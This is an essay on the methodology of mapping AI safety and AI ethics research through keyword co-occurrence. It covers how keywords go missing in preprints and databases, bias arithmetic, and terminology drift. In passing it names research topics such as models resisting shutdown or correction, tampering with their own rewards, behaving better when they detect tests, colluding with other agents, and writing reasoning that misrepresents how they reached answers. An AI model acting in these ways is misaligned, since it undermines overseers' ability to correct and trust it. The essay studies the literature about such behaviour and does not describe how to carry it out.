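The ranking in Azmi and colleagues' list is unreliable even if every count is accurate. "Reinforcement Learning" appears 66 times and "Reinforcement Learnings" 38 times. If the plural appears only on records that also have the singular, the topic has 66 papers, but if the two never appear together, it has 104. Likewise, "Language Model" and "Large Language Model" together cover between 55 and 87 papers. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the list which topic is larger.

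Mixing can also distort the map. Index terms from one thesaurus tend to arrive together, so they look closely related. If every record with "Article" also has "Human", the association strength of the pair is

608 × 26 / (26 × 32) = 19.

By comparison, even if every record with "Reinforcement Learning" also had "AI Safety", that pair would score only 608 / 223, or about 2.7. VOSviewer would therefore place "Article" and "Human" close together, although the link shows only that a medical database indexed the papers.

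Full counting makes this worse because records with more terms contribute more pairs. The record in *Tip #50* has 21 different Emtree terms, which produce 210 pairs, while a paper with five author keywords produces ten. The threshold of five occurrences would remove many of the rarer medical terms, but not the general ones.

Including index keywords allows a paper without author keywords to appear on the map if an indexer has described it. The *Content Coverage Guide* reports that Scopus displays index terms for 80% of the titles it covers. An analyst who wants wider coverage could reasonably use both kinds of keyword, but should say so and remove terms such as "Article". The keywords in the long-term risk group probably come from authors, since general thesauri are unlikely to contain "superintelligence". So the broad division into technical safety, governance and long-term risk is more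 credible than the ranking.

The most frequent keyword, "AI Safety", occurs 223 times, but it was one of the two search terms Azmi and colleagues used. The other, "Safe AI", is also in the top 20. Every record had to contain one of these phrases somewhere, so how often they appear as keywords is almost no evidence of what the field studies. Azmi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the count for "AI Safety" as a sign of current interest in safe and ethical AI. At least 335 of the 608 records (55%) have neither phrase as a keyword, so a search of the keyword field alone would have missed most of the collection.

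Index keywords can also affect which papers a search finds, because the default Scopus search covers them. In *Tip #50*, an example search for papers on smartphones or mobile apps that also mention body mass found 1,430 papers with index keywords and 598 without. The effect on a search for "AI safety" is probably much smaller, because older thesauri don't have the term. Azmi and colleagues could have checked by running the search both ways.

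### Reading the papers and adding keywords

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh avoided many of these problems by reading every paper they included. Their search required a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. The last requirement can't have excluded many papers, since "model" and "system" both counted.

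They narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers by rejecting any that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation, or applied only to a very specific use. The aircraft battery review on Azmi and colleagues' most-cited list would very likely have been rejected for the last reason.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added their own keywords to those the authors had chosen as they read each paper. Some of the added keywords described the problem or method, and others the type of contribution, such as "algorithm" or "framework". They revised the list as they went and used the result to sort papers by risk and by method. Missing author keywords matter much less with this approach, because someone has read the paper anyway, but the categories depend on two people's judgement. They acknowledge this bias and expect it to be minimal in a collection of 383 papers, but a larger sample doesn't correct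 a bias that affects every paper in the same way.

They drew their map from words in titles and abstracts instead of keywords. They set VOSviewer to count each term once per paper, include terms found in at least ten papers and apply its relevance filter. The map has four clusters:

- **People and society:** trust, accountability, health and the safe development of AI. This is the largest cluster.
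- **Safe reinforcement learning:** controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments.
- **Supervised learning:** mainly making classifiers accurate despite noise and outliers.
- **Adversarial attacks and defences:** mostly for deep neural networks.

For each cluster, they name an older engineering tradition with similar concerns. Safe reinforcement learning resembles control theory, noise-resistant classifiers resemble reliability engineering, and adversarial attacks resemble cybersecurity. The cluster on people and society shares its purpose with safety work in aviation and medicine. They argue that AI safety therefore extends a long history of making technology safe, and that equating it with existential risk leaves out most of the published work. They state explicitly that they don't want researchers to neglect existential risk.

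The counts of risk types support this. The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, includes both the papers that discuss existential risk directly and mathematical work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

However, these categories record the problem a paper addresses, which may differ from why its authors care about it. A researcher who fears human extinction might write a paper on learning human preferences, which would count under "lack of control enforcement". The review provides good evidence that published safety research covers many technical problems, but weaker evidence about how many researchers are motivated by existential risk.

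### Would preprints have changed the result?

Excluding most preprints could bias the review towards Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's conclusion, because catastrophic risk research often appears in preprints and forum posts, while work on noisy data fits easily into engineering journals. The search terms may have biased it in the same way. Statisticians commonly use "robust" to describe methods that tolerate noise and outliers, and noise and outliers turned out to be the largest category.

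Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), allows a partial test. It enlarged the safety collection to 1,780 papers by adding publications, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. If it kept all 383 papers from the first review, 78% of the new collection is new material.

The later analysis describes AI safety as mainly "anticipatory" and focused on risks from AI capabilities. Topics found almost exclusively in the safety papers include systems that repeatedly improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. None of these stood out in the first review.

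But researchers kept working on the older technical problems. The study covers the safety papers and a similar number of ethics papers. Among those that barely engage with the other field, about 410 address noise and outliers, and about 680 address robustness and adversarial resilience. Most of the 680 must be safety papers, since the study reports far more work on adversarial robustness in safety than in ethics.

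The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding preprints, because other things changed too. The second collection runs to July 2025, so it includes much more research on large language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the 35 laboratories and researchers through earlier surveys of AI safety, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This probably favoured people who worry about advanced AI. "Anticipatory" is also relative to AI ethics, where researchers more often study harms that have already happened. Some of the added papers are hardly about safety. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list self-supervised learning, a general technique for training models on unlabelled data, among the methods exclusive to AI safety.

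So leaving out preprints probably made catastrophic risk look like a smaller part of the field than it is, but it doesn't explain why the first review found a broad technical field. The annotated data are public, so researchers could test this by comparing preprints with peer-reviewed papers from the same years.

### Two maps of AI ethics

The themes that a keyword map finds in AI ethics can depend on which publications the analyst searches. Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligen\*" and "ethic\*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. They kept only English-language journal articles from 2015 to 2025, which left 6,084. Using CiteSpace, they identified themes such as algorithmic fairness, privacy, self-driving cars, medical AI and education, and found a shift from theoretical debate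 towards regulation and practical measures.

Medicine is prominent in this map partly because the search matched the word "ethics". *BMJ Open* published 98 of the articles, more than any other journal except *AI & Society*. The abstracts of its study protocols routinely include a section headed "Ethics and dissemination", which states whether an ethics committee has approved the research. A protocol for testing an AI tool for reading X-rays would therefore match the query even if it never discussed the ethics of AI. The word "interpretable" similarly brought decision trees into the map by Juric and colleagues.

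Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead took their 1,775 ethics papers from two specialist conferences, AIES and FAccT. These papers' distinctive topics are algorithmic bias, racial disparity, facial recognition and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. Qiu and colleagues kept only journal articles, which excluded these conferences' proceedings. Both collections are reasonable samples of work called AI ethics, but they would give a funder very different impressions of the field.

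Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much the safety and ethics papers engage with each other. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored the papers, and 95.4% fell into a category called "disengagement". The label is rather harsh, since a paper on noisy data may have no reason to discuss ethics. About 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to the other field. This fits Roytburg and Miller's finding that researchers mostly write with others from their own community, and adds useful evidence from the content of papers instead of their author lists.

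On 272 papers, the model's agreement with the two researchers was initially only moderate for engagement (kappa 0.48) and fair for integration (0.38). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't independent evidence that the model was right.

### Where the three safety studies agree

| | Juric and colleagues | Azmi and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
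|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | Scopus | Web of Science, Scopus, citations from 11 papers |
| Papers up to | 2019 | June 2025 | November 2023 |
| Fields searched | Almost all | Title, abstract, author and index keywords | Title, abstract, author keywords |
| Sample | At least 3,052 | 608 | 383 |
| Terms analysed | Keywords of unstated type | Apparently author and index keywords | Title and abstract words, plus keywords extended by hand |
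| Prominent topics | Interpretability, AI ethics | Reinforcement learning, language models, governance | Noise and outliers, safe reinforcement learning |

All three studies found rapid growth in the field and a substantial amount of work on adversarial attacks. The two from 2025 also found that reinforcement learning is central and that research on people, society or governance forms a separate group. These findings are fairly robust, given how differently the analysts selected their papers, although all three studies relied at least partly on Scopus.

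The studies disagree about interpretability. Juric and colleagues found that it was the main source of growth, and it is the largest safety topic in the recent studies of conference papers. But neither "interpretability" nor "explainable AI" is among Azmi and colleagues' top 20 keywords. Many interpretability researchers presumably never use the phrase "AI safety", so a search for that phrase misses them. Long-term risk, by contrast, is prominent in Azmi and colleagues' map, where the search phrase favours people who identify with the field. It is much less prominent in the first review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, where the search term "robust" brings in a lot of general machine learning.

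Differences this large can arise even within the same database. Juric and colleagues' general query was also "AI safety" or "safe AI", but they added queries for individual topics and searched nearly all fields. Azmi and colleagues' search returned only 74 records from before 2020, while Juric and colleagues counted more than 40 times as many papers with the keyword "machine learning" alone.

Other findings do depend on the database. "Article" and "Human" are frequent keywords because Scopus adds medical index terms, and a map made from arXiv records would contain neither. According to the *Content Coverage Guide*, which has figures from March 2023, Scopus displays preprints on author profiles, which probably explains why Azmi and colleagues' records include none. *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, a study that compares Web of Science with Scopus, criticises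 research on AI ethics for mostly relying on a single database. The same criticism applies to Azmi and colleagues, who recommend that future studies combine several databases.

None of the three studies reports how many of its papers had no author keywords. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't need that figure because they read the papers. For the other two, readers can't tell whether the keyword counts describe nearly all of the collection or only the papers that authors or indexers labeled.

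## Whether papers without keywords differ from papers with them

A keyword map gives an accurate picture of a field only if the papers with keywords cover roughly the same topics as the papers without them. There is little direct evidence on whether this is true of AI safety. However, simple arithmetic shows how large the error could be, and gaps in databases have misled researchers before.

### How papers lose their keywords

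A paper can be missing from a keyword map for three reasons. The database may not include the paper. It may include the preprint but list no keywords for it. Or the paper may have appeared at a conference that doesn't ask for keywords, so the published version has none either. Switching to a database with more preprints helps only with papers that the old one left out. Matching preprints to their published versions helps only if the published versions have keywords.

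Many of the empty keyword fields come from arXiv, which has no field for author keywords. Its record for a paper always has an identifier, a title, authors and an abstract, and authors choose at least one subject category. They can add comments (often the number of pages and figures), a report number, a DOI and a reference to the published version. Mathematicians and computer scientists can also add codes from outside classification schemes. For example, one computer science paper from 1999 has the code I.2.6, which means "learning".

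Other databases can copy arXiv's records every night in any of the several formats described in arXiv's guide, *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*. None of these formats includes keywords, because arXiv never collected them. The guide also warns that the date on each record is the date of its latest change, and that arXiv has updated records in bulk several times. An analyst who mistook these dates for posting dates would put many old papers in the wrong year.

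Many authors print keywords in the PDF anyway. For example, Liu (2021), in *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection*, lists seven under the abstract, including "topic search" and "bibliometric analysis". Anyone who opens arXiv's copy can read them, but a program that downloads the record cannot. (Recovering such keywords from the text is a separate problem, which comes later.)

Some other preprint servers do ask for keywords, including Preprints.org, which takes papers from all subjects. A database that combines servers can therefore have keywords for some preprints and not others. Clarivate's *Preprint Citation Index* (2023), a presentation for users in Romania, counts 82 Romanian preprints from arXiv, 28 from Preprints.org and 13 from three other servers. If the index contains only the keywords that servers supply, a keyword map of these preprints would leave out the two thirds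 from arXiv and probably show much less mathematics and physics than Romanian researchers post.

### What the databases do with preprints

According to Elsevier's *What are preprints?*, Scopus includes preprints only for authors who already have peer-reviewed publications in Scopus. This restriction could matter a good deal for a young field. If a student's first paper is an arXiv preprint on AI safety, it would be missing, unless perhaps a co-author already has such publications. Scopus also doesn't link a preprint to its published version, so an analyst has to match the two before copying any keywords across.

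Coverage grew from more than 600,000 preprints on four servers in August 2024 to over 2 million on seven servers by July 2025, but arXiv alone now hosts over 3 million papers. Elsevier's coverage starts in 2017, partly because it thinks most older preprints have either become published articles or never will. The cutoff is reasonable as a general rule, but it excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

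Web of Science keeps preprints in a separate database, outside the Core Collection, which is the part that most bibliometric studies search. Clarivate's *The Preprint Citation Index* announced the database in 2023, with nearly two million preprints from five servers, including arXiv. Even a search of all Web of Science databases excludes preprints unless the user changes a setting. However, the database links preprints to their published versions in the Core Collection, which Scopus doesn't do.

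An analyst who follows the usual procedure in Web of Science gets no preprints, and one who uses Scopus gets an uneven selection. OpenAlex includes preprints alongside other works, although it has had a large gap in its arXiv coverage.

### Published papers without keywords

A preprint without keywords may still have none after publication. The paper templates for NeurIPS and for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much research on language models appears, have no place for keywords. ICML's template accepts keywords but stores them in the PDF's hidden metadata instead of printing them. The NeurIPS version of the Christiano paper on learning from human preferences has no author keywords, so matching the arXiv preprint to it would not provide any.

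Scopus may add index keywords to a paper that has no author keywords, but these generic terms appear to have distorted the map by Azmi and colleagues.

Journals in ethics, law and medicine generally print author keywords, while several of the leading machine learning conferences don't. So, other things being equal, a map of AI safety research made from author keywords should show too much governance and applied work and too little technical work on the newest models. If Azmi and colleagues had used author keywords alone, the technical part of their map might have been smaller.

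Papers in other fields also lack keywords. *Structure or Anarchy*, a study of 163 journal and conference papers on cybersecurity education, found keywords in the metadata of only 12.4% of them, or about 20 papers. Four of the five most cited papers had no keywords at all, but when so few papers have keywords, the same might well be true of any five. Papers with keywords only in their text attracted more citations than papers with keywords only in their metadata. The numbers are small, but this difference suggests that where a paper's keywords appear can be related to its other characteristics.

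### When missing keywords are harmless

If a faulty export deletes the keywords from every tenth record, the loss has nothing to do with what the papers are about, so the remaining 90% still represent the full set on average. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random.

Suppose that all journal papers have keywords but only a tenth of preprints do, and that preprints with keywords cover the same topics as preprints without them. The raw keyword counts are then biased towards journals, but an analyst can correct this by counting each preprint with keywords ten times, because it represents itself and nine others. This correction doesn't work if a preprint's topic affects whether it has keywords. The data are then missing not at random, and weighting by year or type of publication won't fully correct the bias.

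There is an exact formula for the error. Let K be 1 for a paper with keywords and 0 for a paper without, and let T be 1 for a paper on the topic of interest and 0 for any other. Writing E for the average over all papers, the topic's true share is E(T), and its share on the map is E(KT) / E(K). The difference between the map and the truth is

E(KT) / E(K) − E(T) = [E(KT) − E(K) × E(T)] / E(K) = Cov(K, T) / E(K).

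The covariance, Cov(K, T), is the share of papers that both have keywords and are on the topic, minus the share expected by chance. The association strength also compares an observed figure with an expected one, but by division instead of subtraction. If papers on the topic are as likely as others to have keywords, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

Take a field with 1,000 papers:

| | Papers | On the topic | Share on the topic |
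|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers with keywords | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Preprints without keywords | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| All papers | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |

The map includes only the journal papers, so it puts the topic at 10% of the field when the true figure is 34%. The formula gives the same error. Papers that are on the topic and have keywords make up 4% of all papers, but we would expect 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6% if having keywords were unrelated to topic. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.136 = −0.096, and dividing it by 0.40, the share of papers with keywords, gives −0.24, so the map's figure is 24 percentage points too low.

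The same result follows from a version that is easier to use:

bias = (share of papers without keywords) × (topic's share among papers with keywords − topic's share among papers without).

Here that is 0.6 × (10% − 50%), or −24 points again. A map can still be accurate when many papers lack keywords if the two groups are similar. If 60% of papers have no keywords but the topic's share differs by only five points between the groups, the error is three points. In the petroleum study, 18% of records had no author keywords. With a difference of 40 points, that would still produce an error of about seven points, enough to change the order of the leading topics.

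More data doesn't help, because with 4,000 journal papers and 6,000 preprints in the same proportions, the map would still show 10%, and that figure would only look more precise. Counting each preprint with keywords ten times worked when a tenth of preprints had them, but it fails here because none do.

Without any information about the preprints, the analyst could still calculate the range of possible shares. The topic's true share would be 4% if none of the 600 were on the topic and 64% if all of them were. A range that wide is not much use to a funder, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 10%. Classifying even a modest random sample of the preprints by their abstracts would narrow the range a lot.

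The map can misstate trends even when the mix of topics within each group stays the same. Suppose that a few years earlier the field also had 400 journal papers but only 100 preprints. The topic then had 40 + 50 = 90 papers out of 500, or 18%. As more researchers posted preprints, its share almost doubled to 34%, but the map shows 10% in both years, so a funder would conclude that the topic wasn't growing.

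### The AI boom of 1991

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see growth where a database has only begun to fill in its fields. Liu found an example in a study of AI research by Fosso Wamba and colleagues, who searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence" in titles, abstracts, author keywords and Keywords Plus. In their data, 1991 looked like a turning point because the number of publications at least doubled that year, most of the 50 most influential papers came after it, and research on AI for social good seemed to begin then.

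Liu suspected that the database was the reason some records lacked abstracts or keywords. To count the records that had abstracts, Liu searched the abstract field for any word beginning with a letter or digit, which should find every record where the field isn't empty. The same method worked for author keywords and Keywords Plus. Liu ran these searches in February 2021 on the three main journal indexes in Web of Science, for publications from 1975 to 2019.

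These are the results for the largest of the three, the science index:

| Records with | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.5% | 7.7% | 66.0% | 77.3% |
| Author keywords | Very few | 2.9% | 24.8% | 63.2% |

The number of records with abstracts rose from 3,375 in 1989 to 469,325 in 1991. Before 1990, the search for "artificial intelligence" could find almost nothing but papers with the phrase in their titles, whereas from 1991 it could also find papers with the phrase in their abstracts.

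Searching abstracts as well as titles could easily double the count. Suppose 100 papers a year have the phrase in their titles and another 150 have it only in their abstracts. The search finds about 100 of them in 1989 and about 200 in 1991, when two thirds of abstracts are available, even though researchers wrote the same number of papers about AI in both years.

Liu concludes that the missing fields explain the apparent turning point "to a large extent". This explains the timing very convincingly. But Liu didn't repeat the AI search on titles alone, which would have shown how much of the jump was real, so the evidence doesn't rule out some real growth in 1991.

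The change was a little slower in the social science index, where the share of articles and reviews with abstracts rose from 2.4% in 1990 to 29.1% in 1991 and 65.4% in 1992. Liu gives several likely causes for the gaps. Web of Science didn't collect abstracts and keywords systematically from publishers before about 1990, and it may have missed some afterwards. Some publications, especially short items such as letters and notices, never had any.

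AI safety hardly existed as a field in 1991, so the jump that year does not distort a map of it. The slower change in keywords matters more. Many of the records without keywords are short items that analysts normally exclude, but even among articles and reviews in the science index, fewer than half had author keywords before 1999. By 2019, 79.7% had keywords, compared with 99.1% that had abstracts. The share with keywords was 84.0% in the social science index and 55.9% in the arts and humanities index. A rising keyword count over these decades therefore partly reflects the growing share of records that have keywords.

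Analysts can reduce this problem by dividing each year's count by the number of records with keywords that year. That corrects for a general rise in keyword coverage, but it doesn't help if papers by philosophers of AI are still less likely to have keywords than papers by engineers. The figures for the arts and humanities suggest that they may be.

### Newer gaps of the same kind

The gap that Miura reported in November 2025 could produce a similar false jump. OpenAlex was missing 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, about 37% of its quantitative biology papers and 74% of its astrophysics papers. It had more than 98% of the papers with DOIs on most other preprint servers. Miura thought DOIs might be the cause, because arXiv began to assign them only in 2022 and the missing papers were mostly from 2007 to 2021.

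arXiv also registers its DOIs with a different agency from many other servers, as Van Eck and Waltman, in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints*, explain. It uses DataCite rather than Crossref, the main registry for journal articles. A database that relied on Crossref would therefore miss arXiv's own records.

If most of the missing computer science papers come from 2007 to 2021, OpenAlex lacked more than 24% of the papers from those years and a smaller share of later ones. A trend line could then jump in 2022 even if researchers posted papers at a steady rate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, and an analyst who didn't know about the gap could easily mistake the release for the cause of the jump.

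It isn't clear whether OpenAlex has fixed this. OpenAlex (2026) reported adding 192 million works from DataCite and repositories in the last quarter of 2025. These could include the missing papers, but OpenAlex may have added them before Miura's count. In its update on the second quarter of 2026, OpenAlex gave language detection, repository locations and missing PDFs as examples of the arXiv bugs it was working on. Missing records weren't among the examples, which could mean that OpenAlex had already restored them or that it hadn't started. An analyst can check in an hour by looking up 200 arXiv papers from 2015 to 2021 in OpenAlex.

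Instead of keywords, some analysts use the topics that OpenAlex assigns to works, but these have also been missing from many works. Augustyn (2026), in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, found that about 27% of works had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Another user, Christos Petrou, replied that the problem began in October and peaked in November. A map of late 2025 based on these topics could have shown a false decline in most fields of science.

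OpenAlex later reported clearing a backlog of 17.9 million works waiting for topics. That is well short of 32 million, though some of the remaining articles may have too little text to classify. Unlike the gap in 1991, this one appeared in the newest records, which matter most for finding hotspots.

Citation clusters and classifiers use fields other than keywords, and those fields have gaps too. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that OpenAlex is more likely to lack references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references in OpenAlex. A map based on citations would leave these articles out or place them badly, whether or not they have keywords.

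Van Eck and Waltman found that almost all the preprint servers they examined supply abstracts to Crossref, but the largest, SSRN, supplies none. Legal scholars and social scientists often use SSRN, so a classifier that took its text from Crossref would sort many papers on AI law and policy by title alone. It might make more mistakes on governance than on technical topics, for which arXiv provides abstracts.

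### Do unpublished AI preprints cover different topics?

An ideal study would compare AI safety preprints that never reached a journal or conference with those that did. The closest evidence is a pair of reviews by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, but comparing them can't separate the effect of adding preprints from the effect of covering later years.

Even deciding which preprints are unpublished is hard from arXiv's records alone. In *Analyzing preprints*, Malički, Sarol and Alperin (2019) examined 28,104 records in arXiv's quantitative biology section and found that half had no DOI or reference for a published version. Some of those papers had probably appeared in journals without their authors updating the record. Authors can also upload papers that a journal has already published, and arXiv has no field to distinguish these from preprints.

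OpenAlex's publication type labels have also been unreliable. Its *An Overhaul of Type Classification* (2026) describes new rules that changed the type of 49.6 million works, about 10% of the catalogue. The number of works labelled as conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million, while the number labelled as preprints fell from 10.1 million to 9.3 million. In a test of 1,000 works judged by three language models, the new types were right 78.1% of the time and the old ones 69.3%. Before the change, a comparison of preprints with conference papers would have left out most of the conference papers, and one made now would still contain a fair number of errors.

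A recent change at arXiv will probably make preprints differ more from other papers. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would accept reviews and position papers in computer science only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. According to 404 Media, arXiv was responding to a flood of low-effort papers generated with AI. The news site reported that arXiv would no longer accept reviews and position papers, without the exception for peer-reviewed ones.

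The rule applies to types of paper rather than topics, but some topics produce more of the restricted types. An experiment on whether a model resists shutdown can go straight to arXiv, while an essay arguing that companies should stop training such models is a position paper and has to wait. Governance, strategy and proposals for new research directions will therefore probably lose more preprints than interpretability or robustness. Moderators might even have treated *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a position paper.

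Any fall in AI governance preprints on arXiv after October 2025 may therefore reflect researchers posting their work elsewhere. For example, Stanford Libraries responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to put reviews and position papers in the university's repository. The rule could also make keywords slightly more common, because a review posted to arXiv now should already have been accepted for publication, and some journals ask authors for keywords.

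A researcher could test for a difference directly in a few days by drawing 250 AI safety papers with author keywords and 250 without, labeling each paper's topic from its title and abstract, and comparing the groups within each year. If a topic made up 10% to 15% of each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points. The test would easily detect the 40-point difference in the example above, but it could miss a five-point difference. Separate results for journal papers, conference papers and unpublished preprints would show whether weighting could correct the bias, but they would need a larger sample.

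### Most important preprints are published later

Defenders of keyword maps can reply that most preprints are eventually published. Malički and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Larivière and colleagues, which found that 64% of arXiv preprints across all subjects later appeared in journals in Web of Science. The study of changed titles mentioned earlier found published versions of 77% of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017. The best work is presumably more likely than average to pass peer review, so a map may lose little by leaving out the preprints that remain unpublished.

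The earlier example shows how strong this reply can be. If 77% of the 600 preprints are later published, regardless of topic, that adds 462 papers, 231 of them on the topic. If all the published versions have keywords, the map covers 862 papers, of which 271, or 31%, are on the topic. This is close to the true share of 34%.

But everything depends on whether the published versions have keywords:

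| Published versions with keywords | Papers on the map | Topic's share on the map |
|---|---|---|
| All | 862 | 31% |
| Half | 631 | 25% |
| None | 400 | 10% |

The top row may be realistic for a field where most papers go to journals. Technical AI safety papers are more likely to go to conferences such as NeurIPS or ICML, so the bottom row could be closer to the truth for them. The reply is much stronger for research on AI ethics and governance, which is published in journals more often.

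The publication rates are also averages across many subjects and predate the recent boom in AI research. They may not apply to a company's safety report or a theoretical paper on agents, whose authors may have little interest in peer review. If papers on some topics are less likely to be published, the map will underrepresent those topics even if every published version has keywords.

Published versions also take time to appear. Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS in May usually get a decision in September and present the paper in December, so even an accepted preprint may not have a published version for seven months. If the conference rejects the paper, the authors will often revise it for another conference, which adds several more months. Databases then need time to add the proceedings.

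This delay has little effect on a map of the past 20 years but a large effect on a search for new topics, because most of the latest preprints have not had time to be published. In the example, an analyst who looked only at the newest papers would see about 10%, and the figure would rise to 31% a year or two later, after the topic had stopped being new.

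## Whether keywords keep pace with a changing vocabulary

Even if every paper had keywords, a trend map could be wrong because researchers keep changing their terms. An analyst who counts "reward hacking" year by year assumes that the phrase keeps its meaning and that most people who study the subject use it. Critics of co-word analysis have disputed since the 1990s that terms keep their meaning. In AI safety, the bigger problem is probably that many researchers use other terms for the same subject.

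### Leydesdorff's objection and Courtial's reply

*Why Words and Co-words Cannot Map the Development of the Sciences* (Leydesdorff, 1997) examined 18 biochemistry articles about a slime mould. They came from one small specialty and appeared within eight years, so their vocabulary should have been unusually stable.

Leydesdorff counted how often 1,287 different words occurred in the introduction, methods, results and conclusion of each article. Factor analysis, which groups words with similar patterns of use, then sorted the words of 17 articles into theoretical, observational and methodological groups. In one article, "increase" fell among the observational terms and "decrease" among the theoretical ones, because the authors reported an increase as a result and inferred a decrease in their conclusions.

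But words could change groups from article to article. Of the 95 words beginning with "a", 39 (41%) did so, including technical terms such as "amoeba" and "ATP". When Leydesdorff compared the articles in pairs, the methodological words correlated significantly in 76% of pairs, the observational words in 29% and the theoretical words in only 18%.

Leydesdorff concluded that co-words can't track a science over time, because measuring change requires something that stays fixed. If two words appear together less often than before, the counts can't show whether scientists have changed their minds about how two things are related or now use one of the words for something else.

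This reasoning seems sound, but the evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests. A word can change its role without changing its meaning, since ATP is the same molecule in a methods section and in a conclusion. A single deviation among 17 articles was enough to count a word in the 41%. Leydesdorff also analysed running text, which includes words that few authors would choose as keywords, such as "ability" and "absence". The study didn't compare early articles with late ones.

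Courtial, one of the inventors of co-word analysis, answered Leydesdorff in a one-page comment, *Comments on Leydesdorff's article* (1998). According to He, Courtial argued that co-word analysis uses words to show links between texts, whatever the words mean, so an analyst needs to know that a word accompanies X in one text and Y in another, but doesn't need its exact definition. Leydesdorff insisted in *Reply about using co-words* (1998) that links alone can't justify conclusions about a topic's strategic position.

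Courtial's reply works for the method's original purpose, following how authors connect their work to other people's. It doesn't help a funder who reads "alignment is a hotspot" as a statement about a subject. But it does suggest checking which other keywords appear with a word, because they often reveal its meaning. When "alignment" appears with "machine translation", for example, it means matching words across two languages rather than making AI systems act in line with human values.

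A standard map gives each keyword a single position, which hides differences in how the word is used across contexts. Heimeriks et al. (2005) tried to preserve these differences by counting combinations of title words and cited references, so that one word could appear in several contexts. Leydesdorff also came to favour references, and *Between Texts and Contexts*, which he co-wrote, calls words "volatile indicators" in contrast to citations. But databases often lack usable reference data for preprints, so this method is hard to apply to much of AI safety research.

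### Four ways for a topic to escape its keyword

Researchers sometimes give an old topic a new name. The 2020 keyword study of AI safety had a category for interruptibility, meaning whether people can safely stop a system. Recent papers on much the same question often use the term "shutdown resistance" instead. On a trend map, the old topic would seem to disappear and a new one would seem to emerge.

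An early example comes from a study of fish farming. "Aquaculture" was a central keyword on the map for 1979, but by 1981 "aquaculture development" and "aquaculture techniques" had replaced it at the centre. The new keywords make it clear that aquaculture research had continued, but a less obvious change of name could easily mislead a reader who doesn't know the field.

An old term can also take on a new meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives the example of "agent", which in technical work usually means a program that maps inputs to outputs, while companies' product descriptions evoke the everyday sense of someone who acts. The paper is mainly about hype, but the word also causes a problem for keyword maps, because a count can combine different subjects into one rising trend. A 2018 safety paper with the keyword "agent" might be about a program that learns to play a simple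 game, while a 2026 paper with the same keyword is more likely to be about a language model that browses the web and runs code.

Some topics are too new to have a settled name. Researchers have found that language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Authors have called this "evaluation awareness", "test awareness" and "evaluation faking", or discussed it under the broader heading of "situational awareness".

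Finally, a paper can be about AI safety without naming the field. Azmi and colleagues' query missed "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", for example. Christiano and colleagues wrote it for machine learning researchers and had no particular need to mention "AI safety".

Merging keywords can help when a topic has been renamed or has competing names, but it can't separate two meanings of one word or add papers that the search missed.

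### Twelve papers under four names

Suppose a collection has 12 papers on whether models recognise tests, three under each of the four names above. If the program maps only keywords that appear in at least five papers, it drops all four names and the topic is missing from the map. A topic with only five papers would appear if they all used the same keyword.

Lowering the threshold to three would restore the four names as separate small dots. The dots might not be close together, because the papers share no keyword specific to the topic and may be connected only through general ones such as "language models".

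Competing names also delay a topic's appearance. A topic with one name reaches the threshold at five papers, but a topic split evenly among four names needs about 20. If the number of papers on the topic doubles every year, that is a delay of two years.

If a thesaurus replaced all four names with "evaluation awareness", the topic would appear on the map with 12 papers. But "situational awareness" can also mean a model's knowledge of what it is and who is using it, or, in engineering, a pilot's or driver's grasp of their surroundings. If ten more papers in the collection used it in these other senses, the merged keyword would have 22 papers, nearly half of them about something else. It would be safer to merge only the other three names, which gives nine papers, and read the abstracts of the papers that use "situational awareness".

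Some merges are uncontroversial, such as when Azmi and colleagues combined "AI safety" with "Artificial Intelligence safety". "Explainability" and "interpretability" are much harder to merge. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means. Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse, and some researchers treat the two words as synonyms, so merging them would be correct for only some papers.

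### What CSET's trustworthy-AI terms retrieved

Probasco and colleagues at CSET asked whether policymakers could use such terms to follow research on trustworthy AI, a broad label that overlaps with AI safety. They took 13 terms from NIST's guidance on AI risk and searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The search found 322,209 papers, or 14%. They had already dropped "valid" and "accurate" because those words brought in papers on subjects such as house prices and wildfires.

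They then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term. Some terms did much better than others:

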